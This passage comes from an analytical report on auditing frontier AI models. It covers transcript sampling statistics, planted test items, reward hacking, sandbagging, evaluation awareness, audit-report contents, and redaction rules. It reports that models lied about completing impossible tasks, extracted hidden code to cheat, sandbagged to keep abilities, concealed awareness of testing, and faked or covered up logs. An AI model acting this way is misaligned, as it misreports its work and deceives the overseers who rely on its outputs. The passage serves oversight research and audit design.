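Dangerous answers may be too rare for a sample to show how many the scorer misses. In the example with a specificity of 0.98, the 940 unflagged answers include about ten dangerous ones. If experts read 100 of the 940 at random, they would find none of the ten about a third of the time. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a usable figure for sensitivity requires about 100 confirmed positives. If one transcript in ten has the fault, people might have to screen 1,000 to find that many.

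Planting answers is an easier way to measure marking errors. An expert who takes no part in the marking writes, say, 20 dangerous answers and 20 harmless ones that sound alarming, and the assessor mixes them in with the real ones. The scorer and the human markers judge them without knowing which answers were planted. A marker who catches 18 of the 20 dangerous answers probably has a sensitivity between 68% and 99%, so a sample of this size is enough to identify a careless marker but too small to confirm that a marker is excellent.

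Evaluators can also plant whole tasks. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, so any claim to have finished it was false and nobody needed to judge the code. According to OpenAI's system card, the model lied about finishing the task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

Planted items tend to be easier to spot than real ones. METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts, partly by instructing models to misbehave. The best AI monitors caught 80–90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. METR warns that many of the prompted examples are obvious, that the natural ones are few and lack variety, and that good results on MALT are not enough to show that a monitor would detect real risks. An assessor should treat the detection rate for planted items as a likely upper limit on the rate for real ones.

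### How many transcripts to read

If a model fails in 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So an assessor who sees no failures in 300 attempts can put a 95% upper bound on the true rate at just under 1%. When there are no failures, three divided by the number of attempts approximates this bound. 300 clean results cannot show that the rate is zero, or even as low as one in 1,000.

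The same arithmetic gives the chance that a random sample from a very large set includes at least one defective transcript.

| Share of the set that is defective | 60 transcripts | 150 transcripts | 300 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 70% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 45% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 14% | 26% |

The table's figures hold only if readers recognise every defect they see. If readers catch only 80%, a sample of 150 from a set with 2% defects gives a 91% chance of finding at least one, and the assessor needs a sample of 186 for a 95% chance. Mohl and colleagues allow for missed defects when they calculate how many clean transcripts would rule out a defect rate of 5%. They get about 75 for human readers, assuming 80% sensitivity, and about 120 for AI scanners, assuming 50%.

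Their experiments suggest that assuming 50% sensitivity was too optimistic for some scanners. They built scanners to find four kinds of fault in tests of AI agents, such as broken tools and answers left where the model could find them. Sensitivity ranged from 17% for a scanner that looked for broken tools to 93% for one that looked for guessable tasks. A scanner with 17% sensitivity would need about 350 clean transcripts. These figures may be too high, because the human graders could see the scanners' output while they marked. The graders also had reasonable disagreements about what counted as a fault.

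Random reading is an inefficient way to find rare misbehaviour. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating, and it uses AI reviewers to choose transcripts for people to read. Suppose that 20 runs in 1,000 are bad and that a monitor performs as well as the best monitors did on MALT. It would flag 16 to 18 of the bad runs and 49 harmless ones, so the experts would read fewer than 70 transcripts instead of 1,000. They should still read a random sample of the unflagged runs, because any bad runs the monitor missed will be among them.

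### Related runs and adaptive attackers

All these calculations assume that the assessor draws transcripts at random from the complete set and that the outcomes of different attempts are independent. Repeated runs of the same task are often not independent. METR runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third.

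Suppose 300 clean trials consist of six runs of each of 50 tasks, and all six runs of a task always turn out the same way. The assessor then has only 50 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to almost 6%. Audit rules should therefore specify the number of distinct tasks as well as the number of runs, and assessors should treat related runs as a group when calculating any margin of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) grouped related results when it corrected an AI judge's count of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. It calculated the margin of error by resampling whole papers, because comments on the same paper are related.

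Attackers pose a harder problem because they learn from their failures. AISI's experts took six hours to develop the method that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and a tally of their failed attempts before then might have looked reassuring. Failed one-off requests, however many, can't put an upper bound on what such an attacker will achieve. A claim about attackers requires a sample of attackers, each with enough time to adapt, which is why the sample cyber rule was based on the number of people who succeeded within ten hours.

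### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is getting a high score through a shortcut the evaluator did not intend, such as finding the answer file instead of solving the problem. The scorer may be working correctly and still count the shortcut as a success.

METR's tests of GPT-5.4 show how much human review can change a score. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it expects the model to complete half the time. It first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human review then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and removing them cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

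Statistical correction could not have replaced that review, because a time horizon depends on which runs succeeded, and a false success on a very long task can matter far more than one on a short task. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then examine the flagged runs and decide which to rescore. An assessor who cannot read code could confirm that METR followed this procedure, but could not have identified the false successes.

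Experts also don't always have a single right answer to find. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The results depended on how METR treated runs with cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
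|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. An audit rule should specify how to treat cheating, set this before the tests begin, and require the developer to report the result under each alternative treatment. A reader who saw only the 11-hour figure would not know how much it depended on that decision.

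An evaluator's instructions can also make it hard to tell cheating from good work. In one cyber test, CAISI told agents not to look up additional information about a vulnerability. It later decided that downloading the target's source code was reasonable, since human researchers would do the same, and rewrote the rule. The clearer instructions also reduced false alarms from its AI reviewers.

Using two detection methods helps to estimate how much cheating remains hidden. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), one method looked for suspiciously high scores and the other used an AI monitor. On a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score check found three cases and the monitor found four, with two in common, for a total of five distinct cases. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations, and the same calculation here suggests a total of 3 × 4 /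 2 = 6 cases, or one that both methods missed. The numbers are tiny, and the estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same cases.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the model's code or actions, but deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, can look exactly like an honest mistake. METR found that monitors needed the model's written reasoning to detect sandbagging well, while the reasoning made little difference for detecting reward hacking. According to Apollo Research (2026), the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to test in ways that minimise the risk of sandbagging.

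In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5.5 did much better. In one of Apollo's tests, it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly even though it had a reason to score below 50%. A sample of its answers would have given an almost perfect score with a very narrow margin of error.

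But in 52% of the samples from this test, the model showed signs of recognising an alignment evaluation. In some, it explicitly called the test a sandbagging or deception evaluation. The answers were correct, so no expert could have found this by marking them again. Apollo found it only because it also examined the reasoning.

Examining the reasoning became less informative with the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which voiced awareness of testing far less often, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The news site Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the model might be less aware, or its awareness might be "less visible to evaluators". Forkast concludes that the model had learned not to voice its awareness. Its evidence is that the model reasoned about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor did at the same level of effort. This is suggestive,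 but thinking about how a task will be graded is different from recognising a safety test. The International Network regards measuring unvoiced awareness as an open research problem.

### Auditing the experts' reading

These cases are a serious objection to an audit in which the assessor never judges outputs. The best reply is that rules can require experts to read the transcripts, and the assessor can then audit how they did it. Such a rule might say:

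> Two experts whom the developer did not choose shall each read every flagged transcript, mixed with 150 unflagged ones drawn at random. They shall not see the scorer's verdicts or each other's labels. For each flag, the expert shall cite the passage that supports it. The assessor shall plant 20 transcripts with known faults in the set and report how many of these each expert caught, how often the experts disagreed, and how the disagreements were settled.

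The citations let the assessor check that a passage exists and another expert check what it means. CAISI also recommends storing human labels so that evaluators can reuse them to test later versions of their reviewing tools. This rule would probably have been enough in the GPT-5.4 case, because the shortcuts were visible in the transcripts and METR had people who could recognise them.

The reply fails when the experts share a blind spot. Two biologists who trained on the same methods may both overlook an unfamiliar route to a dangerous product, and their agreement would make the audit more confident but no more accurate. AI scorers have the same problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had two AI models judge whether agents had cheated. The judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs. On a small set of mostly difficult cases, people disagreed with the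 judges' shared verdict 5 times out of 23. That rate would be lower on ordinary cases, but it shows that agreement between judges doesn't establish accuracy.

Planted items do not solve this, because they contain only faults somebody has already thought of. Different tools and experts with different training help. Mohl and colleagues' scanners detected some faults that their human reviewers would have found difficult or impossible to identify unaided. But an assessor cannot calculate the rate of faults that everyone has missed, so a finding of no defects should always list the kinds of defect the experts looked for.

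Expert reading also fails when the records are unreliable. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) identifies missing context, such as instructions, actions or outcomes, as the most common obstacle to reviewing transcripts. A careful reader can notice these gaps but may miss deliberate concealment, as in the Hugging Face break-in. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect their logging tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

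After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had evidently been able to detect it. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection. A sample of transcripts would look clean whether the model had behaved well or evaded detection, and a larger sample would reduce only the sampling error. The assessor therefore needs to compare a random selection of transcripts with a record that the model could not have altered, such as network traffic logged on a separate machine. This comparison would reveal false accounts of what the model did, but not reasons the model left out of its written reasoning, and METR accepts that some sandbagging probably cannot be detected from transcripts. The assessor can then report that experts found no sign of a disposition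 in the records, but not that the model lacks it.

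## What the assessor must report, and what may be withheld

An assessor may have good evidence that experts found no sign of a dangerous tendency in a model's records, yet write a report that leads readers to believe the tendency does not exist. Audit rules should therefore specify what the report must contain, how the assessor words the conclusion, and what anyone may remove before publication.

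### The contents of a report

Suppose a developer claims that, from July to September 2026, its monitor covered at least 99% of internal sessions with Model M in each of its ten research teams. The assessor picks 300 random sessions per team from the computing-cost records and checks whether each one appears in the monitoring log. The report would need at least these entries.

| Item | Sample entry |
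|---|---|
| Claim | The monitor covered at least 99% of internal sessions with Model M in each of ten teams |
| System version | Model M, builds 4.1 to 4.3; monitor version 7 |
| Dates | Sessions from 1 July to 30 September; audit work from 5 to 23 October; report signed on 30 October |
| Access | Received: monitoring log, cost records, interviews with 12 engineers. Refused: staff messages |
| Work done | Traced 3,000 sessions from the cost records to the log |
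| Findings | All 3,000 appear in the log |
| Confidence | If the monitor had missed 1% of a team's sessions, a sample of 300 would contain none of them only 5% of the time |
| Dissent | One member of the audit team suspects that very short sessions never reach the cost records. The developer disagrees; its reply is attached |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the monitor or adds a computing cluster |
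| Corrections | A contact address and a dated list of changes to the report |

Accountants have detailed rules for some of these items. The IAASB requires that a report be dated no earlier than the day the practitioner obtained the evidence for it, and that the conclusion be kept separate from recommendations and other comments. It also bars wording that implies an expert has taken on part of the practitioner's responsibility.

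Evaluators often report a score with no margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

Editing can easily remove dissent from a report. Brundage and colleagues want a report to state the auditor's reservations and, where appropriate, the company's objections and how the auditor dealt with them. An auditor should also report disagreements within the audit team. In the example, the team member who worries about short sessions has found a way the claim could be false even though the log contains all 3,000 sessions.

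### Audit Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outsiders. Only seven specified the evaluators' resources, such as access, computing power and time. Three covered the evaluators' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even these mostly described the people who provided human scores for comparison. None gave criteria for when its findings would become obsolete.

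An audit card is a structured summary of this context, which an evaluator can publish separately or add to an existing report. It has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. Under each heading, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. A card for the monitoring audit would add the assessor's qualifications and who paid, which are both missing from the table above. It would also state the assumption that the cost records list every session.

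Cards help readers interpret an audit, but a poor audit can still have a complete card. In the survey, a report could earn full marks for its treatment of review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that the extra paperwork may burden small organisations and that someone still has to verify what the auditors disclose. Their interviews with ten experts suggest that policymakers lack time and technical background and tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level. The card therefore needs a summary that a non-specialist can follow, with the conclusion and its main limitation next to each other.

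### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the monitor covered at least 99% of sessions in each team." For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk. The usual wording, as in the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), is that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the information is wrong.

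That wording can mislead readers who don't know the convention. An assessor who interviewed three managers and sampled 20 sessions could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention. Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work done and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

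Most short evaluations of AI systems can support limited assurance at best. Brundage and colleagues use that term for AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels, and concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. Limited assurance is still useful when an error would do little harm. But the IAASB notes that the consequences of a wrong conclusion can be so serious for users that only reasonable assurance is meaningful to them. This would apply to a claim that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon.

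A single report can give different levels of assurance for different claims. The assessor of Model M might give reasonable assurance on the monitor's coverage, which it can count, and limited assurance on whether staff respond promptly to alerts. The report should state the level beside each conclusion, since readers will otherwise assume the higher level applies to all of them.

### Four forms of conclusion

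An unmodified conclusion is one given without reservations. The IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, sets out when auditors of financial statements must give a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer. The choice depends on whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and on whether the effects are pervasive, meaning roughly that they spread through the accounts or could affect a substantial proportion of them. The same scheme works for the claim about Model M.

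| Evidence | Form | What the assessor concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records for all ten teams; every sampled session is in the log | Unmodified | The monitor covered at least 99% of sessions in each team |
| A disk failure destroyed one small team's log for September | Qualified | The claim holds, except for the possible effects of the missing log |
| Complete records; 30 of 300 sessions are missing from the log in one small team | Qualified | The claim holds, except in that team |
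| Complete records; 30 or more of 300 are missing in seven teams | Adverse | The claim is false |
| No cost records for any team, so no independent list of sessions | Disclaimer | The assessor expresses no conclusion |

The lost log would not matter if the developer had a reliable backup. Under ISA 705, an auditor who cannot carry out one procedure does not face a scope limitation if another procedure provides enough evidence. But if the team with the lost log had run half of all sessions, or had been testing the most dangerous version of the model, a qualified opinion would understate the gap and the assessor should disclaim an opinion.

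A sample can also be too small to confirm or refute the claim. If two of 300 sessions sampled from a team were missing, the estimated coverage would be 99.3%, but the true figure could be just under 98%. The assessor should then draw a larger sample before choosing a form of conclusion.

An assessor who disclaims a conclusion must still report known problems. If the cost records are missing but an engineer has shown the assessor a machine with no monitor, the report must describe both. The IAASB also bars an auditor who disclaims an opinion on a whole set of accounts from giving a clean opinion on part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. An AI developer would have an obvious reason to publicise the clean part. An assessor may reach separate conclusions on claims that are really separate, so the rules should list the claims before the work begins.

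### When the developer refuses access

Suppose the developer supplies records for nine teams but refuses to for the tenth. The assessor can assume the worst about the tenth team, give a best estimate of its coverage, or decline to reach a conclusion about it.

Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company withholds records without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, meaning they should assume the records are unfavorable. This is one of several safeguards against selective disclosure in their proposal, along with random samples of logs and protected channels for whistleblowers. If refusing had no consequences, a company could hand over its best records and withhold the worst.

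They cite ISA 705 as a precedent, but it only partly supports them. An auditor may issue an adverse opinion only after obtaining enough evidence that the accounts are wrong. When managers block access, the auditor must ask them to lift the restriction, raise it with the board if they refuse, and look for other evidence. If these steps fail, the auditor qualifies the opinion, withdraws, or disclaims (gives no opinion). IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the latest Irish version, still distinguishes accounts the auditor has found to be wrong from accounts the auditor could not check. Financial auditors therefore penalise a refusal mainly by declining to give a clean opinion. That can be a heavy penalty for a company whose lenders expect one, but few people are yet obliged to react when an AI assessor disclaims.

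Buck describes the choice of how to score withheld information as a trade-off between good incentives and accuracy. If assessors give their best guess about whatever a developer withholds, any developer doing worse than that guess benefits from withholding. If they give a bad score instead, outsiders can't take the score at face value, and the developer can dismiss the assessor as uninformed.

An example shows when the two aims conflict. Ten developers each know their own monitoring coverage, which ranges from 90% to 99% in one-point steps. An assessor credits any silent developer with the average, 94.5%, so the five with lower coverage stay silent. Those five average 92%. Once the assessor lowers the estimate to 92%, the developers at 93% and 94% gain by disclosing, which lowers the silent group's average again. This repeats until only the developer at 90% has nothing to gain by disclosing,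 and assuming the worst about it is also accurate.

Economists call this process unravelling, and it depends on developers having no other reason for silence. A developer with 99% coverage might still refuse because the cost records would show competitors how it divides its computing power. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies on safety, initially rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little about it. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible or usable. The rating had given the people best placed to press for more disclosure a reason to ignore the rating.

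An assessor can score disclosure separately from conduct. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google zero for failing to disclose what it pays for licensed training data. That score is accurate as a measure of openness but would be misleading as a measure of whether Google pays fairly.

When a developer refuses a request, the assessor should usually decline to conclude on the affected claim, and publish what the developer refused and the reason it gave. Customers, insurers or regulators can then treat the missing conclusion as a failure, which penalises the refusal without making the assessor assert something it doesn't know. A board that must decide on a release tomorrow may also need a best estimate, which the assessor can give under a separate heading with a range and its reasoning. The assessor can defensibly assume the worst about a narrow fact when other evidence supports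 that assumption, for example if the developer deleted a log the day after the assessor asked for it.

### Conclusions from evidence readers cannot see

Even when the developer gives full access, readers will not see everything the assessor saw. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as a criticism, for basing a report's conclusion on facts the report does not state. The withheld facts may belong to the developer, as in METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, or to the assessor, as when it keeps its test tasks private.

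If the assessor of Model M reports that "the monitor was off on one cluster for nine days", readers have to trust that the assessor is telling the truth. If the assessor instead writes "On the basis of confidential records, we consider the monitoring adequate", readers also have to trust the assessor's judgment of what is adequate. Only the second statement is evidence-laundering in Buck's sense. A reader who thinks nine days is far too long could object to the first statement, but would not learn from the second that the monitor had been off.

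Private evidence is still useful because developers will show an assessor material they would never publish. Without that material, outsiders could assess little beyond the public product. Anyone can check a report based only on public evidence, but such a report sometimes omits the most important risks.

Assessors can reduce how much readers have to take on trust. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers try to mark each place where non-public evidence informed their conclusions, but they did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report. In its review of Anthropic's earlier sabotage report, METR did examine the company's redactions. It found that they were accurately marked in the public version and, on balance, justified by the reasons Anthropic had published. Rules should ask assessors to check a company's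 redactions as well as its argument, so that readers know an outsider has examined both.

Publishing the facts is better when they are not sensitive in themselves, when readers could reasonably weigh them differently, or when the assessor has an interest in the outcome. A range or a percentage is often enough. For example, the assessor could report that the monitor missed "between 5% and 10%" of a team's sessions without revealing how many sessions the team ran.

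Comparisons between developers make private evidence harder to obtain. Buck points out that a company has more to lose by sharing information if the assessor will use it to rank the company against its rivals, and says METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is deliberately very hard to use for comparisons. That design suits a reader who wants to know how large the risk is overall, but a bank choosing between two models would get little help from the report and would need separate audits against a common criterion.

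### A redaction procedure

Assessors and developers both have legitimate reasons to withhold material. ISED advises evaluators to withhold hazardous datasets, techniques that would help people misuse a model, and enough of their test questions to prevent developers from training on them. It suggests different versions of the report for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers, who may need details of a vulnerability to fix it. Evaluators who cannot publish a dataset can still explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps give invented examples.

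The following clauses could govern removals at the developer's request. The deadlines are examples.

1. The developer may ask the assessor to remove only specific trade secrets, details that would help someone attack its systems or bypass its safeguards, hazardous scientific information, personal data, and privileged legal communications.
2. The developer has ten business days after receiving the draft to list each passage, its category and the harm that publication would cause. After that, the assessor may publish.
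3. The developer may not have a finding removed because it is unfavourable. It may never remove the scope, the form of the conclusion or the list of refused access.
4. The assessor shall replace each removed passage with the most informative wording that avoids the harm, and mark the place and the category.
5. An arbitrator whom both parties chose before the audit shall settle disputes within five business days. Meanwhile, the assessor may publish the rest and mark the disputed passages.
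6. The first page shall state whether the removals affect any conclusion, and which. The developer may not edit this statement.
7. The board's oversight committee, and any regulator entitled to the report, shall receive the full version no later than publication, with a list of every change that the developer requested.
8. The developer may correct factual errors at the draft stage by supplying evidence. The assessor shall record corrections separately from redactions.
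9. The assessor shall mark anything it withholds on its own account, and give the reason.

Suppose the draft report on Model M states that the monitor missed 6,000 sessions because it was off from 3 to 11 August on cluster K-7, where a team was trying out a new training method. The developer asks the assessor to delete the whole sentence. Under these clauses, the developer could have the cluster's name and the training method removed, but not the gap in monitoring. If it argues that competitors could use the 6,000 figure to work out how many experiments it runs, the assessor could instead write that the monitor missed 8% of the team's sessions, which still shows that the 99% claim is false for that team.

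Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the board and relevant executives would receive the full report, other staff could receive a lightly redacted one, and the company could publish a summary that the auditor attests is fair. Arbitration, or eventually a standard-setting body, would settle disputes over redactions. This protects secrets well, but it lets the company choose what to put first in the summary, so it would be safer for the assessor to write the public version.

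### Confidentiality and independence

Developers could object that details which are harmless separately can be revealing together. A competitor might work out a training method from a date, a cluster's size and the number of staff involved. The procedure allows for this if the developer explains how the details combine, and the assessor can usually remove one of them and keep the others. Ten days may also be too short to review a report of several hundred pages. The assessor can shorten the final review by sending factual sections as it completes them, while keeping the conclusions until the end.

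Sometimes the developer will have a good reason to remove most of the evidence, for example if it would show attackers how to bypass the safeguards under test. The procedure would allow this, but it would require a first-page warning that readers cannot check the conclusion, and the board would still see the evidence. A regulator's copy needs its own protection, because public records laws may otherwise make it public.

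Critics of current practice doubt that a report is independent if the developer can edit it at all. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI is a useful test, because OpenAI had broad rights to redact the report. METR and OpenAI agreed on wording to describe what was missing. Where OpenAI did not allow a verbatim excerpt of an agent's reasoning, METR sometimes paraphrased it in curly brackets, so that readers could tell it from the original. A statement on the first page indicated whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. METR used a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

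Such a statement is useful because it can warn readers even when the developer can block publication of the facts. But it depends on the assessor's view of what is important, and it covers only removals. METR also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its report in response to OpenAI's comments. Some of those edits may have improved the report, but readers cannot tell from the published text. The list of requested changes in clause 7 would let the board or a regulator judge whether the edits had weakened a finding.

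Someone could find what an assessor left out of the first draft only by comparing the report with the assessor's working papers. The IAASB requires practitioners to keep records that would let an experienced outsider understand the work, the evidence and the main judgments, including how the practitioners dealt with information that contradicted their conclusion. AI assessors should keep the same kind of records, and the contract should let a second assessor or a regulator read them without the developer's permission.

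## Testing, revising and enforcing the rules

A second assessor reading the first one's working papers may find that the first followed a rule exactly but the rule was flawed. By then, a board may have released a model based on the report. Rule writers can catch many such flaws earlier by testing the rules on evidence whose contents they already know.

### Trials before use

A trial of the rules needs two assessors who did not help write them and a file like one a developer would supply, with logs, test results, policies and interview notes. Each assessor applies the rules to the file independently. The rule writers then compare the assessors' conclusions claim by claim.

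Take an invented rule: "The assessor shall confirm that a senior manager approved each release before launch." The file covers 20 releases. One assessor counts 20 approvals and the other counts 14. In two of the six disputed cases a deputy signed. In one, the manager wrote "fine by me, subject to the biology results". In the other three, the manager approved the release after staff had begun using the model but before customers had. Neither assessor was careless, because the writers had not specified who counts as senior, whether approval can be conditional, or which launch they meant. A better version would be:

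> For each release, the assessor shall find a written approval by a person listed in the annex, dated before anyone outside the development team could use the model. The developer shall have met every condition in the approval by that date.

Two new assessors should try the new version, since the first pair now know what the writers intended.

Both assessors can also miss the same thing, so someone other than the writers should plant defects in the file. These might include a test run on the wrong version of the model, a log with an hour cut out, and an unfavourable result that appears only in a footnote. Which defects each assessor catches or misses helps to locate the fault.

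| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both assessors miss a defect | No step in the rule would reveal it | Add a step |
| Only one finds it | Vague wording, or a skill that only one of them has | Ask which step revealed it, then rewrite that step or require the skill |
| Both find it but reach different conclusions | The rule does not link findings to conclusions | Fix the conclusion for each finding |
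| Both report a defect that isn't there | The rule treats something harmless as a failure | Narrow the rule |

As with planted transcripts, a dozen planted defects can expose a bad rule but can't establish that a rule is good.

The writers can also ask a few engineers to look for ways to follow the rules to the letter while making the claim false. For the approval rule, an engineer might suggest having a listed manager approve the whole year's releases in January. The writers would then require each approval to cite the test results for the version being approved.

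### The Carnegie Mellon pilots

Few rule sets for AI have been even partly tested. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, cite earlier research in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective. Their own assurance framework is one of the exceptions. It grades every stage of a system's life from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. It also has an overall grade for cases where the assessor did not get enough access.

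Two of the researchers applied it to systems at two organisations, each with more than 1,000 employees. At the private firm they interviewed four people who had worked on the document-tagging tool, which the firm had already withdrawn. At the public agency they interviewed seven people, including three future users, about the housing-allocation tool, which was still in testing. The team also used the first pilot to develop the grading rubric and then to fill gaps in the interview questions, so only the housing pilot tried out materials that already existed.

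The interviews did reveal problems. The firm's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover at both organisations had left gaps in what people could remember, which is a good reason to start an audit early.

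The team also gave six experienced practitioners a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views. They generally thought the framework was sound and easy to learn. Two did not think the process was error-prone, but three thought errors could come from assessors' differing skills or judgments, among other causes. One of those three warned that the consequences could be "quite severe". One practitioner considered the framework less suitable for general-purpose AI, which includes frontier models.

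The study could have settled this disagreement by having two assessors grade the same system separately, but it did not. Two researchers independently coded three interview transcripts and largely agreed, but they were identifying themes in what people said, not grading a system. The team collected no data, performance results or documentation from either organisation, so it could not test the half of the rubric that grades outcomes. The researchers also knew that the tagging tool had failed before they looked for reasons, and explaining a known failure is much easier than finding a hidden defect. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and call for longer studies that compare teams using the framework with teams that don't. The accounting firm PwC, which could profit from a market for AI assurance, sponsors the centre that partly funded the work.

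### Who should write the rules

Developers know their own systems best. An outsider might write a rule about a monitoring log without knowing that the log omits some training jobs. But a developer that writes its own rules can relax them when they become inconvenient. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the American policy group ARI, would therefore let developers contribute to the standards but not write them.

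A professional body could give AI auditors shared standards, exams, a code of conduct and a way to expel members, as accountants already have. Outsiders could then compare different firms' results. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence says that she helps clients define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time", because clear standards don't exist. Fathom is a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI. The main weakness of this option is that the profession does not exist yet. Its members would also be paid by the companies they audit.

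Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* for a standing board that would keep updating both audit methods and standards. They think publishing fixed standards does active harm, because inconsistent and quickly outdated documents pile up and nobody follows them. For example, in less than a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and began taking in and producing images. In early 2023, AutoGPT chained together copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that earlier audits had not tested. A permanent board could respond to such changes and would have a clear duty to do so. But it would have no power unless someone made developers follow its standards, and industry could capture it, a danger that Manheim and colleagues acknowledge, citing the history of drug regulation.

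An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have set up a state commission to publish standards for AI audits, according to an Assembly analysis. The enacted version has no commission.

Only a government can make rules binding on every developer, including those that would never volunteer. But governments tend to be slow, short of staff and subject to political pressure. ARI wants federal examiners to do all the checking at first, but doubts that the government could keep up as the number of developers and models grows. Rules from many governments may also conflict. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's audit laws, partly on the grounds that they could add to regulatory fragmentation, and that OpenAI supported them.

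These options can be combined. A government could decide how much risk is tolerable and make compliance compulsory, while a standing board of technical experts and assessors maintained the procedures. Developers could comment on drafts, provided the board published their comments.

### Revising without softening

At every revision, developers can ask for easier requirements, usually with a plausible technical reason. ARI proposes a ratchet, under which the regulator could change the technical requirements at each review but could not reduce the public's safety margin. If one developer showed that a stronger measure was feasible, the regulator could require it of all developers.

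The sample cyber rule sets its margin at fewer than one in ten skilled attackers succeeding within ten hours. Attackers' tools improve, so testers should update their tools each year while the criterion stays the same. A developer might ask to relax the criterion to one in five because it now detects and bans attackers sooner. It would have to show that the attackers who got through would do no more harm in total than the old criterion allowed.

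The ratchet works only if people can compare margins before and after a revision, which is difficult when the test changes. One remedy is to apply the old and new rules to the same evidence for one cycle and investigate any claim that passes only under the new ones. Another is to keep the trial file with its planted defects and require each new version of the rules to catch everything the old one caught. The writers should add defects from recent incidents, such as the records that agents faked during the Hugging Face break-in. If a developer asks to drop a step, the writers can remove it in a trial and see which defects go undetected.

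A ratchet also gives developers a reason to hide good safety work, since anything they demonstrate may become compulsory. That reason is weaker if the requirement also binds their competitors. An emergency may require a change between reviews. Such a change should only tighten the rules, and should lapse unless the next full review confirms it. No change, urgent or routine, should apply to an audit already under way. Otherwise, a developer could see the draft findings and then lobby for a new criterion.

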